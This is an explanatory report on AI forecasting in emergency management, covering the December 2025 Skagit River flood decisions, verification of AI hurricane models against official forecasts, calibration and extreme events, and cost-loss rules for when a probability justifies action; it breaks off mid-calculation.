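# AI decision support in emergency management: real-time predictions, shared situation pictures and the risk of over-reliance

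## Who decides in an emergency, and where does an AI prediction enter?

Emergency management is the work of preparing for, responding to and recovering from events such as floods, storms, wildfires and large accidents. In the United States, counties and cities do most of it, and state and federal agencies help when an event is too large for them to handle. The people who do this work have always depended on predictions of how high a river will rise, which way a fire will spread or how badly hurt a caller is. Artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning computer models that learn patterns from data, now supplies some of those predictions. Most such systems provide *decision support*, meaning that they offer information or recommendations and a person makes the decision.

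That division of labour fails if the person adds nothing. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. The alternative is *calibrated trust*, which matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Many agencies also look at predictions together in a *common operating picture*, a display or data set about an incident that several agencies see and use at the same time. Researchers disagree about how much shared understanding such a picture produces.

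### A flood on the Skagit River

The Skagit River flows out of the Cascade Mountains in Washington State, past the town of Concrete and then the cities of Burlington and Mount Vernon. Skagit County published forecasts and orders during the December 2025 flood, so the steps from measurement to evacuation are easy to follow. The county's bulletins do not mention AI, but an AI forecast would have had to go through the same steps.

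The path starts at a gauge on the Sauk, a tributary with no dams upstream, where the US Geological Survey reports the river's flow every 15 minutes. The University of Washington's *Just how big were the December 2025 floods?* puts the peak there at nearly 85,000 cubic feet per second, around 11 December, roughly a 30-year flood. A gauge measures only water that has already arrived, so a day's warning requires information about the rain.

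At the National Weather Service's regional River Forecast Centers, one forecaster prepares the observed and predicted rain, snow and temperature, and a hydrologist produces the river forecast, according to NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency. The National Weather Service says forecasters feed the river models between 6 and 48 hours of predicted rain, depending partly on how confident they are in it, and then examine and adjust the results. The official forecast therefore already includes human corrections. A local weather office then publishes it. In Texas, the local office issues the river centre's forecasts and writes the flash flood warnings itself, according to the National Weather Service's *NWS Forecast Office "Battle Rhythm"*. Another National Weather Service schedule for Texas has a new official river forecast every six hours, with no updates between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless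 heavy rain justifies longer hours, so a county official can easily be working from a forecast that is several hours old.

The Weather Service issued a flood watch for the Skagit River on 5 December. Three days later, the elected county commissioners declared an emergency, which let staff buy supplies without competitive bids, and the county's Department of Emergency Management opened its emergency operations centre (Skagit County, 2025). The watch became a warning at 10:15 that night, according to the county's bulletin the next morning. In a later bulletin on 9 December, the county reported that the expected crest (the river's highest point) at Concrete had risen by more than three feet and asked people in low-lying areas to plan for evacuation. By 5 a.m. on 10 December, the predicted crest was 23 hours away, and the county recommended that the upriver towns leave. Later that day, it told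 everyone in the 100-year floodplain, the land with a one per cent chance of flooding in any year, to leave immediately.

| Date of bulletin | Highest crest forecast, Concrete | Highest crest forecast, Mount Vernon | What the county did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December | 37.22 ft | 36.01 ft | Declared an emergency, opened the operations centre |
| 9 December, morning | 36.98 ft | 36.34 ft | Passed on the flood warning |
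| 9 December, later | 40.65 ft | 36.91 ft | Asked residents to plan for evacuation |
| 10 December, evacuation notice | 46.13 ft | 42.13 ft | Told the whole floodplain to leave |
| *Measured crest* | *41.1 ft* | *37.73 ft* | |

The county therefore had almost six days' notice of a flood, but only about one day's notice of the predicted scale that led to the valley's evacuation. The river crested about five feet below the forecast behind the evacuation order at Concrete and more than four feet below it at Mount Vernon, according to measurements that Skagit County published on 12 December. This hardly makes the order a mistake. The county called both crests historic, and the Oregon public broadcaster OPB (2025) reported that on Friday morning, after the river had peaked, water from a slough ran into homes in Burlington and prompted more urgent warnings. But whoever decided on Wednesday could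 not know whether the forecast would prove too high or too low.

How a forecast is presented also matters. On 10 December CW3E (2025), a weather research centre in San Diego, reported that about 80% of its ensemble (many runs of one weather model from slightly different starting points) predicted at least four inches of rain in 24 hours near the Skagit. The county's bulletins gave river crests to the hundredth of a foot with no range, so a commissioner or farmer reading them could not tell how much the model runs disagreed.

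### Who holds the authority

One person, the *incident commander*, directs the crews at the scene of an emergency. When several agencies share responsibility, their senior officials form a *unified command* and run the response jointly. Under Skagit County's emergency plan (2022), the sheriff's office, public health, emergency management and public works form a unified command at the start of any significant incident.

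Agencies coordinate resources and policy from a separate *emergency operations centre*, a room or virtual space away from the scene. Its staff gather and share information, track requests for equipment and people, and, in a Skagit River flood, settle competing claims on scarce resources. The plan requires agencies to send representatives who can commit their agency's resources, because stopping to phone for permission would cause delays. A duty officer is on call around the clock to receive warnings before the centre opens.

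Elected officials rank above both. The county commissioners and the mayors are responsible for emergency management in their own jurisdictions, and under the plan, elected or appointed officials typically decide on emergency declarations and large-scale evacuations. The county's evacuation notice of 10 December does not name who made the decision, and across the county line officials have openly disagreed about who may make it. The Herald's *In light of Silvana flood confusion, who can order evacuations?* (2024) describes a 2022 wildfire during which fire chief Eric Andrews, the incident commander, decided to evacuate more than 400 homes, and a member of the county's emergency staff asked whether he was allowed to. Snohomish County later clarified that incident commanders can trigger an evacuation. A spokesperson for neighbouring King County held that only the county executive can issue the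 recommendation, and Andrews disagreed. If people are unsure who is responsible for a decision, they will also be unsure who should question the forecast it is based on.

The time left to act shrinks as a warning moves toward the public. According to the Samish Indian Nation, the public alert telling residents around Concrete to evacuate went out at about 3 p.m. on 10 December, less than 16 hours before the river crested there. An hour earlier, the chief of the Washington State Patrol (2025) had authorised state firefighting resources for Skagit and Snohomish counties at the request of four local fire chiefs. Officials ordered about 78,000 people out of the floodplain, and teams in Mount Vernon were still knocking on doors on Thursday, according to Newsday. Dam operators were also making decisions. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *USACE dams reduced flood risk during December 2025 storms*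 describes how Corps water managers shared forecasts and reservoir plans with Seattle City Light, the electric utility. The amount of water operators hold back or release changes the flood that everyone downstream is trying to predict.

Crews can make some decisions from a gauge reading, without a forecast. For example, the Division Street Bridge in Mount Vernon closes when the river reaches 36 feet, according to My Everett News' *The City of Mount Vernon Issued Evacuation Notice* (2025). Evacuation decisions need a forecast, because by the time the gauge shows a dangerous level, the roads out may be under water.

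AI can enter this chain at almost any point, including the rainfall forecast, the river model, a map of the streets likely to flood, a summary for the operations centre or the draft of the alert. None of these uses changes who has the legal authority to decide, but they do change what the next person can check. A hydrologist can compare an AI rainfall forecast with gauge readings and other models, while a commissioner receives only a crest height and a firefighter only a list of streets. If the forecasters miss an error, everyone after them will probably miss it too, because each has less time and less of the underlying evidence than the person before.

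### Situational awareness

These people need *situational awareness* as well as individual forecasts. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) summarises the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 account of this as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding their meaning and projecting how they will develop. On the Skagit, perceiving means reading the Sauk gauge. Understanding means realising that this water adds to a river already in flood and is heading for Mount Vernon. Projecting means expecting that the bridge will close and that people who have not left by evening may have to go another way.

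AI tools can be sorted by these levels. Software that finds damaged houses in aerial photographs works at the first level, a system that condenses fifty reports into a paragraph works at the second, and a flood forecast works at the third. A person who receives only the third-level output, without having followed the first two levels, has very little basis for judging it.

### How experienced commanders decide

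Command doctrine tends to describe decision-making as a cycle of collecting information, analysing it, generating several courses of action, comparing them and choosing the best. Research on experienced responders has found a quicker process, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in his recognition-primed decision model. An expert recognises a situation as a familiar type, which brings a workable action to mind, usually without a second option being considered. If in doubt, the expert imagines carrying out the action to see whether it would work. If the situation is unfamiliar, the expert first has to build a story that explains it.

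The best recent survey evidence comes from Australia, where Bearman, Hayes and colleagues (2025) questioned 154 people from fire, emergency and parks services for *The current state and future needs of decision making*. About 69% said they mostly or always knew the right decision when they arrived at an incident. But 79% also said they mostly or always weigh up different options before deciding, so the pure version of Klein's model does not describe them either. Both figures are self-reported, and nobody checked how often these people were right, so the first measures confidence rather than accuracy. The most likely explanation is that recognition comes first and deliberation follows where there is time or doubt. Interview participants said structured analysis was more common in incident management teams than at the scene, and more common for critical decisions. This is consistent with an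 older study summarised in the report, in which fire commanders mostly acted on recognition at familiar, well-resourced fires. At unfamiliar fires that were hard to read, they formed a working hypothesis, acted on it cautiously and revised it when feedback contradicted it.

A ranked list of options helps someone who is still comparing them, but an on-scene commander has probably settled on an action before the list appears. A recommendation that matches that action adds confidence whether or not it adds information, while a conflicting one must be resolved as the fire grows. One of the Australian interviewees had seen incident controllers use structured analysis "to support their own bad idea", and AI recommendations could be used in the same way. A comparison of options is more likely to be useful in an operations centre, where there are hours to decide and a team to debate the choice.

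Kern and colleagues blame this mismatch for the limited use of digital decision support at the tactical level. They argue that many systems deliver large amounts of data and assume an analytical user, which can add to the mental load. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since they draw on accident investigations and earlier research and do not report a trial of a tool. Complaints in the Australian survey are consistent with this explanation. Of the respondents, 29% said the decision tools their organisations gave them took too long to use, 31% said the tools did not apply in most situations, and a third regularly used unofficial ones. The official tools were mostly written procedures and checklists. AI advice would be faster, but it would still have to fit the incident.

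Acting on a familiar pattern can still be dangerous. In 2013 firefighters at a burning fertiliser depot in West, Texas, saw what looked like a structure fire and attacked it in the usual way. The ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed several of them. Kern and colleagues use the case to show how reasonable the familiar pattern looked at the time. It also suggests that a machine might help an expert most by pointing out the one fact that does not fit the pattern, which a recommended action alone does not do.

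### What emergency managers want from AI

From December 2025 to March 2026, Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations as part of an initiative to advance AI in emergency management. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, report that officials from jurisdictions of all sizes most often named situational awareness as their greatest challenge. Officials described watching several platforms at once and copying information between systems that cannot exchange it. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," said one county official. They feared that they would misread a key sign among all this information and fail to act, or act wrongly. The ranking comes from a first round of workshops with officials from only 14 jurisdictions,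 so it is less certain than the finding that these problems exist.

Participants then identified 40 uses for AI and were most interested in predictive analytics for decision support. But they doubted the accuracy of current models and worried about misuse, a loss of oversight and impaired human judgement. Some were particularly worried about language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because less experienced staff might miss errors in the output and base recommendations on them. Some staff already use such models through personal accounts. Participants thus wanted AI to help them make sense of too much information in too little time, but feared relying on it too heavily for that same task.

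Greenberg and Anderson's principle is that AI should augment human judgement while officials remain accountable. In their example, an experienced planner validates a language model's output, but many places have no such planner to spare. They cite a 2025 Argonne National Laboratory study which found that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or fewer, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. If an agency has only one employee, the person who used the model because they were short of time must also check its output.

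## What can AI predict in real time, and where do the predictions fail?

How closely an official needs to check a forecast depends on how its model works and how often it has been wrong. The best evidence comes from hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts for Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms, scores every forecast after the season, including its own. Since 2025 it has also scored AI models.

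### How a learned forecast works

A conventional weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for the movement of heat, moisture and wind. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters a computer adjusts until the outputs match past weather. The leading example in hurricane forecasting is Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026).

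The training data for DeepMind's cyclone model include about 20 terabytes of past global weather, recorded at grid points roughly 28 kilometres apart. This grid is too coarse to capture the small core of a hurricane clearly, so a model trained only on these data forecasts winds that are too weak. DeepMind therefore added a database of about 10 megabytes in which experts had recorded the position, top wind speed and extent of nearly 5,000 past cyclones.

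To make a forecast, the network takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart, with 84 weather variables at each grid point, and calculates the weather and any cyclones six hours later. That output becomes the newest snapshot and the step repeats, 60 times for a 15-day forecast. If X is the weather and C the set of cyclones, the probability of a whole sequence of T steps is the product of the probabilities of the single steps:

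p(X₁…X_T, C₁…C_T | X₀, X₋₁) = ∏ p(X_t, C_t | X_{t−1}, X_{t−2})

An error in an early step therefore carries over into every later one.

A single run gives one possible future. To get probabilities, DeepMind adds random variation to the network at every step and combines several separately trained networks, so that repeated runs diverge. If 300 of 1,000 runs bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecast probability is 30%. Each 15-day run takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), and the company increased the number of runs per forecast from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. The extra runs matter most for unlikely outcomes. If an event has a 1% chance, 50 independent runs will all miss it about 60% of the time, while 1,000 runs will almost never all miss it.

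The scoring rule used in training also affects how well a model handles extremes. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) warned that a model trained to minimise its errors tends to smooth out sudden strengthening. Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach 80 knots or 140. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 110 knots, which will be wrong by 30 knots either way. Alet and colleagues instead used the *continuous ranked probability score*. For a set of runs, this is the average distance between the runs and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of runs. Lower scores are better. For this storm, a forecast of 110 knots in every run scores 30, while a set with half its runs at 80 and half at 140 scores 15. Training with this rule therefore rewards a model for covering both possibilities.

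The learned model still depends on the older forecasting system for its starting snapshots. These come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which combines observations with a physics model to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. This takes time, so the AI forecast arrives about six and a half hours after the moment it starts from, however fast the network runs. Forecasters compensate for the delay by shifting the previous run to match the storm's latest observed position and strength.

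### DeepMind's model against the official forecast

Alet and colleagues tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024, retraining it for each year on earlier data only. Five days ahead, its average position error was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 kilometres for ECMWF's physics ensemble. The physics ensemble was that accurate only about 3.75 days ahead, so the AI model gave roughly 30 more hours of warning. Three days ahead, the AI model's wind speed error was 3.75 knots lower than that of the US government's specialised hurricane model.

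Forecasting a live season is a harder test than forecasting past storms chosen by the developer. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, scored the Hurricane Center's official forecasts and DeepMind's model on the same sets of cases from 2025. The table gives the average error in the storm's position, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

| Time ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
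|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The five-day figures are based on 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 Pacific ones, many of them for the same few storms, so small differences mean little. The model had no clear advantage in predicting wind speed. Three days ahead, the model and the official forecast both had an average error of 14.6 knots in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better, with an average error of 10.5 knots compared with the model's 12.9.

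Through 6 September 2026, the model's five-day track forecasts again beat the official ones, by as much as 30%, while its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a blend of several models that corrects for their recent biases. Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic had only one hurricane all season, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026), and it formed in October, after those figures appeared.

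James Franklin, the former Hurricane Center branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures, is a co-author of DeepMind's paper, as are Cangialosi and Martinez. But the scoring leaves little room for favouritism, since it compares archived forecasts with the path each storm took.

Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October. The physics-based ensembles had placed its landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, while DeepMind's model predicted the timing to within a few hours three days ahead, according to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. A county relying on the physics-based forecasts would have planned for at least a day more than it had to evacuate. In 2025, about three days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall in Jamaica, the same AI model gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly. But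 Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that both the Hurricane Center's science officer and DeepMind cautioned against judging a model by one storm.

The official hurricane forecast and DeepMind's model are hard to compare as human against machine, because the Hurricane Center's forecasters also use AI. They have had AI output since June 2025, and in 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the blends that guide the official forecast, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The official forecast also trails the model partly because forecasters choose to adjust a predicted track gradually. They accept some loss of accuracy because officials cannot call and cancel an evacuation every six hours. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model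 had the lowest track errors overall but jumped around from run to run. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, as Local 10 reported. The steadier forecast may well have been more useful to someone who had to order evacuation buses.

The average official hurricane track forecast is off by 30 to 40 miles for each day ahead, according to the National Hurricane Center's *What the Models Are Telling Us*. Four days out, the error is often large enough to put the storm two counties away from where it was forecast.

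Nobody can fully explain why the AI model does so well. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that this makes forecasters uncomfortable, and Google DeepMind calls the model's accuracy at such coarse resolution an open research question. Forecasters can't judge when to distrust the model by inspecting how it reached a forecast, so they have to compare it with other models. Its errors overlap only partly with those of physics models. When Alet and colleagues added it to the Hurricane Center's standard blends in a test on past storms, track errors fell by 28% on average and intensity errors by 6%. The blend also beat the AI model alone on intensity at longer range, which is a good reason to keep running the physics models.

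Other AI models have done much worse. Local 10 described the intensity forecasts of ECMWF's AI model as worse than a simple estimate from past storms. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that a correction introduced in August 2026 cut the error in test cases from around 70 knots to about 23. Emergency managers can therefore tell almost nothing about a forecast's quality from the label "AI".

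### Checking a probability

A *calibrated probability* is one that matches how often the event happens. When a calibrated system gives a 20% chance, the event follows about one time in five. No single forecast can show whether a system meets this standard, since an event with a 20% chance may or may not occur. To check it, an analyst groups many forecasts by their stated probability and counts what followed. The numbers in this example are invented:

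| Stated chance that a storm forms | Forecasts | Storms expected | Storms that formed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 19 | About right |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 42 | Stated chance too low |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 36 | About right |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 28 | Stated chance too high |

The Hurricane Center checks its own outlooks this way. In these outlooks, human forecasters estimate the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi and colleagues counted 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were close to how often storms formed, but in the seven-day outlook, storms formed somewhat more often than forecast when the stated chance was 10% to 30%. The center issues outlooks every six hours, often for the same disturbance, so the forecasts amount to far fewer than 664 independent tests.

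A related check for an ensemble, the *spread/skill ratio*, compares how much the runs differ from one another with how far their average is from the truth. A ratio near 1 is good, and a ratio below 1 means that the runs agree more than they should, so the system is overconfident. Alet and colleagues report a ratio close to 1 for storm tracks and somewhat below 1 for intensity. DeepMind's newer model had slightly smaller average errors but was generally more overconfident than its predecessor about intensity and size, according to *WeatherNext 3* (2026). An update can therefore improve a model's average accuracy while worsening its calibration, so an agency that has learned how far to trust one version should not assume that the next deserves the same trust.

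A well-calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. If 30% of disturbances become storms, a forecaster who says "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which disturbances will become storms. Calibration also doesn't determine how high a probability must be before someone acts, because that depends on what each party stands to lose.

### Floods, fires and damage

Evidence on other hazards is thinner, and much of it comes from developers. Google offers the widest range of public systems. Two of its executives, Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, describe the following:

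| Hazard | Main input | Output | Lead time | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River floods | Weather data and features of each river basin | Forecast of flooding along a river | Up to 7 days | About 150 countries |
| Urban flash floods | Weather data, with past floods taken from public reports | Areas at risk | Up to 24 hours | Cities |
| Wildfires | Satellite images | Edge of the active fire | None, since it maps the present | 34 countries, on Google Search and Maps |
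| Earthquakes | Motion sensors in Android phones | Location and strength of a quake that has begun | Seconds | Android users |

These figures measure how early and how widely Google can issue flood information, but not how many floods the systems miss or how many alerts are false.

The river model is the best documented. It is attractive mainly because it works on rivers without gauges. It learns how rain becomes river flow in measured basins and applies the pattern to similar unmeasured ones. Nearing and colleagues at Google (2024) reported in *Nature* that its five-day forecasts of extreme floods were at least about as reliable as same-day estimates from the European Union's global flood model. To test this, they had to hide the records of gauged rivers and treat those rivers as unmeasured. The test is sensible, but the developer ran it, and rivers with gauges may differ from those without.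 A county with good gauges and its own hydrologists, like Skagit County, also has a local forecast that is a stronger benchmark than a global model.

Flash floods lack even this kind of record, because a street that floods for an hour rarely has a gauge. Google used its language model, Gemini, to turn millions of public reports into a data set of past floods. A neighbourhood whose floods are seldom reported will supply few examples, so the resulting forecasts may be weakest there.

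Detecting a wildfire and predicting its spread are separate tasks. Google's boundary maps show where a fire is burning now. The company is also working on FireSat, a set of satellites meant to check for fires as small as five metres by five every 20 minutes. Early detection gives crews more time, but deciding whether to evacuate a valley also requires a forecast of the fire's spread, which depends on the wind, the slope and how dry the vegetation is. A small error in the wind direction can put the wrong town in the fire's predicted path.

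Damage-mapping tools such as Google's SKAI compare satellite or aerial images from before and after a disaster to estimate which buildings have already been hit, so that search teams and relief agencies know where to look first. The images show roofs and debris well but can miss flooding on the ground floor of a house with an intact roof, and cloud or smoke can hide whole districts. A blank area on a damage map may therefore mean either no damage or no usable image. AI that listens to emergency calls instead makes predictions about individual patients.

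*Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026) reviewed 198 studies of automated emergency response, covering floods and wildfires among other hazards, and found little testing under stress, limited checking of decision algorithms and inadequate design for safe failure. An emergency manager offered a flood or fire product should therefore ask how many hits, misses and false alarms it has produced in places like their own.

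### Missing instruments and altered hazards

The accuracy of an AI forecast depends on the observations it starts from. Direct measurements are sparse over the open ocean, where hurricanes gain much of their strength, and satellites capture only part of a storm's structure, according to The Conversation's *Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity* (2026). Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track forecasts were more accurate while US coastal watches and warnings were in force. They believe this is because more data is available then, including measurements from aircraft that fly into the storms. A country without such flights may get a worse forecast from the same model.

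A forecast can't be checked where there are no instruments, so if a model misses a flood on an unmeasured river, the miss may never appear in any statistics.

A disaster can also destroy instruments when people most need them. If the gauge on the Sauk River had failed on the night of 10 December 2025, the river model could have continued to run on forecast rain, but without the measurements that correct it. Its output would have looked much the same on a screen. If a display keeps showing the last value received, the river appears steady even though the gauge has failed. The time of the last observation therefore matters as much to an operations centre as the forecast itself.

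Responders change some hazards. On the Skagit, dam operators held back water while forecasters were predicting the flood. A model trained on past floods has also learned how operators ran the dams in those years, so its predictions will go wrong if they do something new. A fire-spread forecast has the same problem once crews cut a firebreak or aircraft drop water. If the fire then stops short of the predicted line, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and led crews to stop the fire. An analyst who counts every such case as a false alarm will underrate a useful model. Hurricane forecasts are much easier to score, partly because responders can't change a hurricane's path.

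### Events without precedent

Researchers call a plausible extreme that nobody has yet observed a *gray swan*. Small changes to the starting conditions of an ordinary event may be enough to produce one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for small changes that would have made Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, far more dangerous. The resulting storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US East Coast in 2012, but had a much lower central pressure, a sign of a stronger storm. The same method gave similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

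An AI model must extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast one stronger than any in its training data. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model called FourCastNet can do this by training versions with and without Category 3 to 5 hurricanes. The version trained without them forecast global weather about as well as the version trained with them but could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. A version that lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin kept some skill at forecasting them there, so it could apply what it had learned from other basins. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based model outperformed several leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

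*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) responds to both studies by testing newer, probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two AI models in operational use outperformed ECMWF's physics ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning handles extremes badly, and they credit probabilistic training and the database of past cyclones.

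These findings can be reconciled. The cyclone database contains earlier Category 5 hurricanes, whereas Sun and colleagues had deliberately removed such examples from their training data. The newer work shows that AI models can forecast severe storms very well when the training data include comparable storms, but it does not show how they would handle a storm that is stronger or intensifies faster than any on record. One such storm occurred in September 2026, when Hurricane Polo went from a tropical depression to Category 5 in 42 hours, faster than any storm recorded before it, according to *Hurricane Polo Shocked Scientists With Record-Breaking Intensification* (Quarnstrom, 2026).

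Agreement among the runs of an ensemble gives little assurance here that the forecast is right. All 1,000 runs come from networks trained on the same historical data, so they can share the same error. A physics model can also fail, but for different reasons, so a large disagreement between it and the ensemble is one of the few warnings a forecaster is likely to get.

### Why a good average is not enough

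Coastal officials fear rapid strengthening most because it can leave too little time to evacuate. Forecasters define it as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It accounted for about 10% of the Hurricane Center's Atlantic forecasts in 2025, an unusually high share, according to Cangialosi and colleagues.

A forecast model's average error can hide rare but large errors. If a model's wind forecasts are off by 40 knots in the 10% of cases when a storm strengthens rapidly and by 8 knots in the rest, its average error is 11.2 knots. A model that is always off by 12 knots has a worse average but is far safer to plan with. The first model could show a Category 4 hurricane of 120 knots as a Category 1 storm of 80, and people who would have left might stay. Real forecasts show the same pattern. In the Hurricane Center's track forecasts from 2021 to 2025, the mean error was higher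 than the median at every lead time because a few forecasts went badly wrong.

A better measure for these cases is the *critical success index*, the number of correct predictions of an event divided by the total of correct predictions, false alarms and misses. Alet and colleagues report that their model scored 0.5 for rapid strengthening in the first 24 hours, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models. This is a large improvement, but a score of 0.5 still means one false alarm or miss for every correct prediction. The Hurricane Center's forecasters outscored the computer models available to them on the same measure between 2023 and 2025, but DeepMind's model was in use for only the last of those seasons, so the comparison does not show whether forecasters still outperform the models.

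An agency choosing a forecast product should ask for a separate score on the dangerous cases and the number of cases behind it. That number will be small, since the whole Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid strengthening in 2025. Most coastal counties will go years without one offshore, so a county's own experience with a model will come almost entirely from days that were easy to forecast.

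## When does a probability justify action, if the parties have different stakes?

A hospital, a school district and a road authority can all believe that a flood has a 15% chance of happening and still be right to respond differently, because they differ in what they would lose by acting needlessly and by doing nothing before a flood. An *action threshold* is the probability above which a party should take a particular protective action. The usual way to calculate it dates from the early twentieth century, and developers now use the same calculation to test whether AI weather forecasts are worth acting on.

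### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, and that the event has probability p. A party that acts pays C whether or not the event happens. A party that does nothing loses L if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

C < p × L, which is the same as p > C/L.

The threshold is therefore the ratio of cost to loss. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of this ratio from earlier studies, including 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, treats ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. At such ratios, protective action is often justified even when the event probably won't happen.

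A yes-or-no forecast serves many users badly. A forecast has value for a user if following it costs less than the better of two fixed habits, always protecting and never protecting. Whether it does depends partly on the user's cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that, for locally unusual weather one day ahead, a single forecast had value only for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. Users with ratios below about 0.06, whom the single forecast failed, have the most to lose relative to the cost of protection.

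An ensemble forecast helps parties with low thresholds for action only if it has enough runs. With 50 runs, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, so a party that acts above 0.5% can't tell whether the probability is that high.

Published value scores also tend to overstate how useful a forecast will be in practice. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes a system for predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, reports the value for each type of user at whichever threshold worked best on the test data. An agency has to choose its threshold beforehand, so it should expect somewhat less value.

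The rule assumes that the probability is calibrated, that protection works completely, and that the party knows its costs, decides only once and cares only about its average expense. Richardson shows how to relax some of these assumptions. If protection is only partial, L becomes the part of the loss that acting can prevent. For a party that especially fears a very large loss, the threshold falls below C/L.

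Decisions to act often don't require precise cost estimates. If evacuation costs a hospital $2 million and would prevent a loss of between $20 million and $80 million, the probability above which evacuation is justified lies between 2.5% and 10%. A 15% forecast exceeds that whole range, so it justifies evacuation at any loss within the estimate.

### Three decisions from one forecast

In this invented example, a model gives a 15% chance of flooding.

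| Party and action | Cost (C) | Loss prevented (L) | Threshold | Average loss without action at 15% | Average loss without action at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: evacuate | $2 million | $40 million | 5% | $6 million | $1.6 million |
| School district: close | $100,000 | $400,000 | 25% | $60,000 | $16,000 |
| Road authority: close an underpass | $5,000 | $1 million | 0.5% | $150,000 | $40,000 |

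At a probability of 15%, the hospital should evacuate and the road authority should close the underpass, because each would lose more on average by doing nothing than by acting. The school district should wait.

Now suppose the model is badly calibrated, and floods given a 15% chance happen only 4% of the time. The school district should still wait, and the road authority should still close the underpass. Only the hospital's decision changes, because it has been spending $2 million to avoid an average loss of $1.6 million, and moving patients unnecessarily. The other two could use the faulty model for years without this error causing a wrong decision. An agency should therefore check calibration most carefully near its own threshold.

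Some AI outputs look like probabilities but can't be used as probabilities. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applied the cost-loss approach to machine-learning forecasts for five volcanoes. One calculation assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that a fifth of missed eruptions cause losses of $20 million, which implies a threshold of about 12.5%. Yet at Whakaari, in New Zealand, the forecasts were worth most when the threshold was between 0.85 and 0.90, across a range of cost assumptions. This is probably because the model's output is a score that rises with danger, and a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of eruption. A user who compared that score directly with C/L would close the island far too often. The agency first has to convert scores into observed frequencies, or find a workable threshold from past cases.

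### Whether to wait for a better forecast

Officials receive a new forecast every few hours, so they can also wait to decide. *A dynamic decision model applied to hurricane landfall* treats preparation as a sequence of linked decisions because the simple rule leaves out the value of waiting for better information.

Suppose the hospital expects a new forecast in six hours. There is a one-in-five chance that it will raise the flood probability to 60%. Otherwise the probability will fall to 3.75%, which is below the hospital's threshold. (The two outcomes average 15%, as they must if today's forecast is sound.) If the hospital can still move everyone in time after the update, the average cost of waiting is

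0.2 × $2 million + 0.8 × (0.0375 × $40 million) = $1.6 million.

Leaving now costs $2 million, so the hospital should wait, even though 15% is three times its threshold. But suppose the delay means that an evacuation could prevent only half the loss. The average cost of waiting is then

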